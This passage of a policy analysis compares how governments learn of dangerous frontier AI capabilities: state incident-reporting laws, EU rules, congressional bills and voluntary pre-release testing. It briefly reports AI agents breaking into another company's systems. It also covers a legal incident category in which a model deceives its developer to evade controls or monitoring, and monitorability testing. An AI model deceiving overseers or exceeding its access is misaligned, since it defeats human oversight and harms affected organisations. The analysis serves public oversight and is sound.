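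A list cannot include abilities that nobody has thought of, which were Chaudhry's main concern. Forecasts can help with these. Palisade wanted companies to estimate when they or others would develop particular security-relevant capabilities. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies tell their home governments before a training run how capable they expect the model to be, then watch for surprises during training. An official can then compare a result with the forecast to decide whether it was unforeseen, rather than guess what the company expected. A company might exaggerate its forecast so that nothing counted as a surprise, but the forecast would still give the government an early warning.

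BIS could also have revised its first wording after seeing a year of reports. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, advises authorities to adjust the wording of their thresholds for cyber incidents so that firms report serious ones promptly.

### False alarms

If the trigger is too sensitive, important reports may get lost among trivial ones. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, objected to a federal rule on cyber incidents for this reason in its *CIRCIA Reporting Requirements Comment Letter* (2024), predicting "a flood of reports on low-risk incidents". SIIA (2024) had a similar worry about the amount of data in BIS's quarterly reports.

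Frontier AI has far fewer potential reporters than cybersecurity. FAS expected 100 to 1,000 capability reports a year, most of them at first from five to ten companies, and estimated that the coordinating office would need $8 million a year. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is enough to have a specialist read each one properly. But the estimate depends on companies being selective about what they report. If ten companies each reported two odd test results a week out of caution, they alone would submit more than 1,000 reports a year.

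A short first notice would limit the work wasted if a finding proved to be mistaken. The developer could say what its testers saw, how confident they are and who can use the model, and the coordinator could ask for more or decide that no more is needed. For the invented finding, a one-page notice on 11 June would have taken little work, even if the result had turned out to be a fluke.

### The incentive not to look

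A company that must report what it discovers can avoid reporting by discovering less. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in a proposal about states that use AI in offensive operations. A state would have to notify others once it had determined internally that certain conditions were met, so it could avoid notifying them by never making that determination. The paper concedes that no change to the notification requirement itself can close this gap.

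The same is true of a capability trigger. A shorter deadline doesn't help if nobody runs the test. Fixing this requires a separate duty to test for particular abilities at particular times, with the results due in each quarterly report so that a missing test is easy to see. Ortega's proposal has a related weakness, since a company could make very few claims in its national security case, leaving few that events could weaken. Ortega suggests that the government review the case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

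Mehta adds that companies may conceal progress if crossing a threshold brings stricter controls, and recommends strong audit powers, penalties for misreporting and controls that tighten gradually. A legal duty to report may not be enough on its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Confidential channels for staff and discoveries by people outside the company provide some check on a company that would rather not know what its models can do.

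Honest testing can also miss capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that developers often discover unexpected ones after release. An event-triggered report can shorten the time between a discovery and the government learning of it, but it does not make the discovery happen sooner.

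### Legal exposure for those who report

A report about a dangerous model could be used against the company that sent it, whether by a regulator, a competitor who obtains it through a freedom of information request, or a lawyer suing over later harm. FAS feared that companies worried about trade secrets and liability would not report. It proposed exempting the reports from freedom of information requests and protecting reporting companies from antitrust claims and some kinds of regulatory liability, as a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information does. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also calls for liability protection for developers that disclose, so that defenders need not depend on one firm's goodwill.

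There is a precedent in aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026). For AI, the protection should cover the act of reporting, but the company should remain responsible for what it did with the model. Otherwise a developer could release a dangerous model, report it promptly and claim immunity for the consequences.

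Protection from lawsuits may not be enough to reassure developers, who may now fear government restrictions on their models more. In June 2026, Amazon's warning about a jailbreak led to export controls on Anthropic's models, and a company that remembers this may hesitate to volunteer similar news about its own product. Mehta proposes legal limits on what the coordinator may do with reported data and a right to challenge its decisions in court. Those measures would protect a company from arbitrary treatment, but the government could still restrict a model if the report showed that it was dangerous.

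## Laws that combine calendars and triggers

BIS never received its quarterly reports, or the faster ones that four non-profits asked it to add. Legislators elsewhere have since passed laws that combine a calendar with a trigger. California, New York and Illinois require reports within days of a serious incident, and summaries every three months. The European Union requires companies to report a large training run, then the model when it goes on the market, and then at intervals afterwards. These laws resemble what the non-profits asked of BIS, but their triggers are different. The American laws usually require a company to report that something has gone wrong, rather than that its model can do something new.

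### California: 15 days and every three months

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect at the start of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 as a narrower successor to SB 1047, an AI safety bill he had vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used for fine-tuning. Any of these developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

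Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Law enforcement can respond faster than the emergency office, according to a staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The developer must still send the office its ordinary report afterwards.

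Large developers must also send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. A developer may instead specify "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and it doesn't need the office's approval. A company could therefore switch to reporting twice a year, the frequency Anthropic asked BIS for in 2024. To challenge a yearly schedule, the attorney general would presumably have to persuade a court that it was unreasonable.

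The word "any" loosens the duty further, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company also doesn't have to affirm that it made none, as BIS would have required for training runs, so the office can't tell whether a company that sends nothing had nothing to report or failed to report. Large developers do have some incentive to make assessments, because they must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if they break it. However, each company writes its own framework, so it largely decides how often to assess those risks.

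### What counts as an incident

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
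- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

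The injury condition can delay reporting by months. Under all three state laws, the theft of a model's weights is not by itself a critical safety incident. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in March without injuring anyone. If someone uses the stolen model in August to disable hospital equipment and patients are injured, the theft becomes reportable only then, five months after defenders could have started to prepare.

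According to the committee's analysis, legislators added this condition, which limits certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, when they narrowed several parts of the bill to meet opponents' concerns. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it leads only to property damage. The wider definition may be left over from an earlier draft. The safety staff whom the law protects therefore work with a broader definition of an incident than the one their employer must use when it reports to the state.

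Deception by a model is the only item on the list that requires no injury or damage, so it comes closest to a capability trigger. It still requires an act by the model, however. If testers provoke the same deception in an evaluation, the company does not have to file an incident report, even though the test shows that the model is capable of it.

When injury is the trigger for an incident report, officials may not learn that a capability has emerged until it has hurt someone. This fits badly with the legislators' own explanation. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that incident reports would let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same sentence.

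### New York: faster, but narrower than planned

New York's first version of the RAISE Act had a wider trigger. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a "safety incident" included any event suggesting a model *could* cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to the weights or a model acting without a user's request, and developers would have had 72 hours to report it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act despite a recent White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding.

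New York Governor Kathy Hochul later signed an amendment that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. It replaced the act's definition of an incident with California's four kinds and reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call a marked departure from California's 15 days. The original text would have required a company to report a theft of weights within three days even if it hurt nobody, but the final text doesn't require a report of such a theft at all. A government that wants early warning would have done better with a 15-day deadline and the original, wider definition, which would have brought in more reports before any harm occurred.

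The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its determination. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which a company might interpret as the point when its investigation ends. New York's wording would also work for a trigger based on capabilities.

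New York also requires summaries of internal-use risk every three months, but a developer can use a different schedule only if the office agrees.

### Illinois: annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour deadline matches New York's. The reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

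The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also provides for summaries every three months, but it lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, with written updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". It is unclear from this wording whether the agency has to approve the schedule or only the updates.

Large developers get an extra year to publish a framework, until 1 January 2028, and annual audits by an independent firm begin on the same date. Incident reports and quarterly summaries still start in 2027. The auditor will check compliance with the part of the law that covers the framework, the reports that accompany new releases, and the summaries. An auditor may therefore discover that a developer skipped a summary or never ran an assessment that its framework promised. No earlier state law gives outsiders a regular chance to catch a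 developer that has avoided running assessments.

However, an audit might not reveal a test missed in January until the following year, and the developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report and send the state a redacted copy. A different part of the act covers incident reports, so the auditor will examine them only indirectly, by checking whether the developer handled incidents as its framework describes.

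### Where a dangerous ability would first appear

In the earlier example, a developer's testers find in June that an unreleased model can discover serious flaws in widely used software, and the developer plans to release the model in September. If this happens in 2027, when all three state laws are in force, the developer doesn't have to file an incident report, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone.

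The three-monthly summary covers only catastrophic risk from *internal use*, while the finding matters mainly because of what outsiders could do with the model after a release or a theft. A company would have to mention the finding if it had assessed, for example, the risk that the model would launch a cyberattack from the company's own systems without supervision. If it had assessed only how criminals might use the model after September, it could leave the finding out of the summary. For the same reason, it could leave out a finding that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen.

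The remaining trigger is a model's release. All three laws require a developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The finding would probably appear there in September, three months after the test. Because the report is public, attackers would learn of the finding at the same time as defenders.

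A company may redact a transparency report to protect public safety or national security. In California, it must then keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone. Redactions are easier to justify for more dangerous findings, so the emergency office might see no more of the worst findings than the public does.

Federal agencies have most of the expertise on weapons and cyberattacks, but they are the last to receive reports. Each state may pass incident reports on to other authorities but does not have to. New York's office may also share the summaries of internal-use risk, whereas California's law does not include those summaries in its list of what officials may transmit to the federal government.

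### The European Union: notice of large models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies allocate computing power before they start training, so they can often know this in advance.

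If a company decided on a large run in late April, BIS would have heard about it in July. The Commission should hear by the middle of May, because its deadline depends on when the company knows about the run rather than on a fixed reporting date. Officials would not learn what the model will be able to do in either case.

A model can come under the EU rules without meeting the threshold. The California committee's analysis quotes an expert report that describes a scientific panel with the power to alert EU regulators to risky models below the threshold. The Commission can also consider a model's evaluation results, dataset size and number of users.

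The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, sets out more detailed reporting. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a "model report", describing the model's systemic risks and the measures taken against them, by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 business days longer if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report. For its most capable models, it must then send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

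The code also contains something close to a capability trigger. A signatory must update the model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds, and one of the code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities. For instance, a developer might find that new tools allow a model already on sale to write working exploits. That could require an update even if nobody had used the model in an attack. The deadline is not fixed, because the company has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to send it. The duty also does not cover the model in the June example, which was not yet on the market.

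The code's deadlines for serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, so a company would have five days to tell the AI Office about a theft that it doesn't have to report in the three American states. The company then sends another report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

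The act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the act, but the code's fixed deadlines don't apply to it.

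### Two bills in Congress

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has a wider trigger than any of the state laws. A company would have to report evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself, even if no incident had occurred. The company would have seven days to report, and the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious matters, so Congress could learn of them up to nine days after the discovery.

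The other bill began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main elements as model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments of catastrophic risk. Obernolte promised "timely reporting of serious safety incidents" but did not give a number of days in that statement.

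The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The state laws contain no comparable power. To use this power before a disaster, the Secretary would need to know about dangerous models that haven't yet caused an incident, so the ongoing assessments matter at least as much as the incident reports.

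The bills have moved slowly. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November. As of early December, neither it nor Moran's bill had become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold the majority.

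Crowell & Moring describe a third idea, a policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell under which developers would promptly report "dangerous cyber capabilities," losses of control and failed safeguards. It would probably cover the June finding, but it is not yet a bill.

### The deadlines side by side

| Law or bill | What starts the clock | Deadline and recipient | Must something go wrong first? |
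|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Determination of, or reasonable belief in, a critical safety incident | 72 hours, office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours, emergency management agency and attorney general | Yes |
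| All three states | Discovery that an incident poses imminent danger to life | 24 hours, police or another suitable authority | Yes |
| All three states | Calendar | Every three months by default, same state offices (in Illinois, the agency) | No, but covers only internal-use risk |
| All three states | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release, public | No |
| EU AI Act | Model meets 10^25 operations, or developer knows it will | Two weeks, European Commission | No, but covers computation |
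| EU Code of Practice | Release | By release, or up to 15 business days later, AI Office | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Calendar, for the most capable models | At least every six months, AI Office | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Reasonable time to update, then five business days, AI Office | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness of a serious incident | Two to 15 days, AI Office | Yes |
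| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Discovery of a listed matter | Seven days, Commerce, then 48 hours to Congress for the gravest | Not always |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Serious safety incident | "Timely", in its sponsor's word | Yes, for incident reports |

### Why legislators combined them

California's reasons are the best documented. After his 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. According to the committee's analysis, incident reports were meant to show what models do after release. The quarterly summaries were included because the most serious risks may emerge "well before deployment", and the transparency reports cover only released models.

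This reasoning supports combining scheduled and triggered reports, but it also supports more reporting than the legislators required. If serious risks can emerge before release, so can the abilities that make a model dangerous when other people use it, and the summaries don't have to cover those abilities. The committee hoped that incident reports would reveal potential harms before they became catastrophes. That was more plausible before the amendments, when some events counted as incidents even without any injury.

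The choice of 15 days is harder to explain. When the committee compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, it called the gap between 15 days and 72 hours significant but did not argue for either number. Pritzker gave a more general reason for signing the Illinois law, saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

### Objections to the deadlines

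Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter that the committee reproduced, they said a company may not know all the facts within 15 days and that the law should allow time to investigate. They called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

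The complaint about missing facts is weak, because an initial report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short plain description, and the developer may amend it later. A company that doesn't yet know whether an incident has occurred hasn't discovered one. A 60-day grace period would do more damage, because a company could file a 15-day report two and a half months after the incident without paying a penalty. The worry about theft deserves more attention, since the summaries may describe weaknesses in a company's control of its own models.

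Anthropic supported SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that New York's amendment may ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. The different deadlines are the easiest part to manage, because a company that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit. Separate offices, each with its own reporting system and its own view of what counts as a reasonable schedule, create more work, as do European rules that require companies to report a different set of events.

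Each state law lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the state has designated the federal rule as at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports at the same time they are sent to the federal government. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. California's committee thought the state's version of this clause might lay the groundwork for a national standard.

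The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to replace the state rules. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" all three states' frontier safety laws, Saxena reported. Companies would have one set of rules, and reports could go directly to the federal government instead of depending on a state office to forward them. But a federal deadline longer than 72 hours would slow the reports that New York and Illinois are about to start receiving. And if Congress copied the states' definition of an incident, the June discovery would still not count as one.

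## The case for voluntary testing before release

Under most of the rules described so far, officials learn about a model from a document its developer wrote. Supporters of pre-release testing would rather have government experts use the model itself, by agreement with the developer. An expert who gets a strange result can try again immediately, whereas a BIS official would have had to send the company a question and wait up to seven days for an answer.

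Testing is also timed to each release rather than to the calendar. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to everyone else on 9 July. Under BIS's quarterly rule, the nearest notices would have been due on 15 April and 15 July, the second of them six days after the public release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the models by then.

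### How CAISI gets to see a model

CAISI's first agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave the government access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

CAISI described its testing when it announced three more agreements in May 2026. Testers often use a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that a refusal doesn't hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers could presumably check a model's answers against secret knowledge about weapons without revealing it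 to the company.

Access after release is useful because developers keep improving finished models, so a test from the spring may be out of date by the autumn.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. That is a steadier flow of information than four reports a year. However, the total seems to include tests of models that were already on sale, so it doesn't show how often the government tested models before release.

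### Why keep it voluntary?

The simplest argument for voluntary testing is that it can start sooner than mandatory reporting. BIS proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 and never finalized it. CAISI's predecessor had signed its first two testing agreements a month earlier, and testing continued after the change of president.

In May 2026, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, endorsed a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies voluntarily give CAISI models with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before release. The government would have time to identify threats and coordinate a response, and Congress would not have to pass a law. The suggestion resembles a capability trigger, except that the company hands over the model instead of a description. The company would still have to decide which capabilities are materially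 new.

The institute also feared that even a well-designed mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. A voluntary agreement gives officials less power to abuse because the developer can withdraw. It is also easier to change. CAISI says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, while BIS would have had to amend a regulation to change its reporting dates.

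There was also a legal reason to make testing voluntary. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argued that the President could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. To see models in the summer of 2026, the administration therefore had to ask for them, unless it was willing to rely on some older power. Industry liked the result. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

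### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 built a larger programme on this practice, but only for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Section 3 of the Federal Register text gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set it up with other agencies.

The first task was to design a classified benchmarking process to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Director of CISA. On a strict reading, the NSA Director only sets the threshold, but the wording could also mean that the Director decides whether each model is covered. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, helps to design the programme, but the NSA Director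 doesn't have to consult it about the determination.

The second task was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

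A covered model goes first to the government, then to the partners and finally to everyone else. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though people often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last and no minimum for the government's access, so a developer that offered the government two days would comply.

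In the earlier example, a developer's testers first see on 10 June that an unreleased model can find serious software flaws. If the company plans to give the model to partners on 1 September, the 30-day window opens on 2 August, 53 days after the discovery but 12 days before BIS would have received the test results under its rule. The company could approach the government in June, since the framework covers models under development, but it doesn't have to. If the testers had instead found that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the order's programme wouldn't apply unless the model also had strong cyber skills. CAISI's agreements, however, cover national security risks in general.

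Section 3 of the order ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

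Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. An early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that a later draft made the review voluntary but gave the government 90 days, and that President Trump withdrew that draft in May, partly because the window was so long.

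### The release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was ready, so its release shows how the administration acted when it had an order but no written procedure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI starts previewing the model to the government |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
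| 26 June | About 20 companies, all approved by the government, get access |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a general release |
| 9 July | General release |

Two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before releasing it. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

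Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. CAISI did more testing during the limited preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. Officials could question these experts directly, which a written report does not allow. But a smaller developer with fewer staff to spare might have struggled to do the same.

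*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest of the three models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit. Sol did not produce a complete working exploit by itself, and OpenAI judged it below the "critical" cyber level in its safety policy. The company also acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That is a good reason for a second group of testers to try things the first group didn't.

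But government testers can add only a limited amount in two weeks. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks that work across many situations had alone used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, an AI chip.

### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios's reporting. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the final details before a briefing on 4 August. It said the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

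The Trump administration has not published its AI testing framework. When asked why, an official said the government doesn't necessarily release unclassified documents. Only developers and researchers who need the criteria can get them, according to tportal. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

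Outsiders therefore have to infer how the framework works from the order and from what companies disclose. For example, Altman said that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as having critical cyber capability. He called the review productive and said it wasn't mandatory, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The programme did at least reach a model that its own developer considered dangerous. His remarks don't cover how long officials had the model or how far ahead of the release they got it.

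### British testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, also ran two sets of evaluations on Astra, which appear in OpenAI's technical description of the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One set covers alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and the other covers monitorability, or whether people can spot misbehaviour, for example by reading the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

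The American order is about what a model can do to other people's computers. UK AISI tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions and whether anyone would notice if it didn't. A government needs both kinds of information, because a model that is good at breaking into systems is more worrying if it sometimes does so without being asked.

British access to unreleased models depends partly on decisions in Washington. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI might have to wait until American officials have finished, or until the model is on sale. Altman expects companies' work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries to become more important as models improve.

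### Does even a voluntary review slow deployment?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, feared that it would, as did others who favour light regulation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the private intelligence firm Stratfor, warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad. OpenAI said that a restricted launch keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

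Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so the government's request delayed it by only 13 days. The preceding month of previews may have added little or no delay, because OpenAI spent several weeks before the launch looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. A review that runs alongside the company's tests can add almost no delay, but once the company is ready to release, every further day of review delays the release by a day.

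A 90-day window would have been much harder to fit in. OpenAI dated Astra's system card 3 September, 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began. With a 90-day window, the company would have had to submit Astra by 5 June, three weeks before its previous flagship reached its first customers. Officials would probably have been testing an unfinished version. President Trump's objection to the longer window was therefore reasonable, at least for companies that release models this quickly.

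OpenAI's point about defenders depends on who the trusted partners are. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A staged release gives organisations like these a head start if they get a model before attackers do, but if the trusted partners are mostly large technology firms, many defenders will wait as long as everyone else.

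### Unpublished criteria

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to the procedure. She argues that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Roughly 100 organisations had early access to models by August, and the government hadn't published any criteria for choosing them.

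She points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment. For example, a company could look up the length of encryption key that brought its product under the rules. Officials could similarly name the kinds of cyber ability that lead to a review but keep the tests secret, because a company that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold.

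Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. Early testing matters most for these developers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Semafor observed that a company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join a programme whose terms it hasn't seen.

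Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that a secret evaluation fails at its basic purpose of giving the public a trustworthy second opinion on a company's safety claims. This is a strong objection if the aim is to reassure the public, but the order's stated concern is security, and a secret test can still warn the government.

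### When the clock starts and stops

De Mooy also objects that nobody has defined when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. For example, the government was involved with GPT-5.6 for about six weeks counting from the first previews, but for only 13 days counting from OpenAI's planned launch. Most of the controversy concerned those 13 days, when partners already had the model, so a precise definition of the 30 days would not have prevented the delay.

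De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would protect developers well but do less for early warning, which depends on when the review starts. Her proposal sets no minimum period, and a government that receives a model two days before its partners do has hardly any time to prepare.

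### How voluntary is it?

Some critics think the programme is too voluntary, while others think it is not voluntary at all. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. Officials would notice a missing quarterly report, but they may not know a model exists if the company never offers it for testing.

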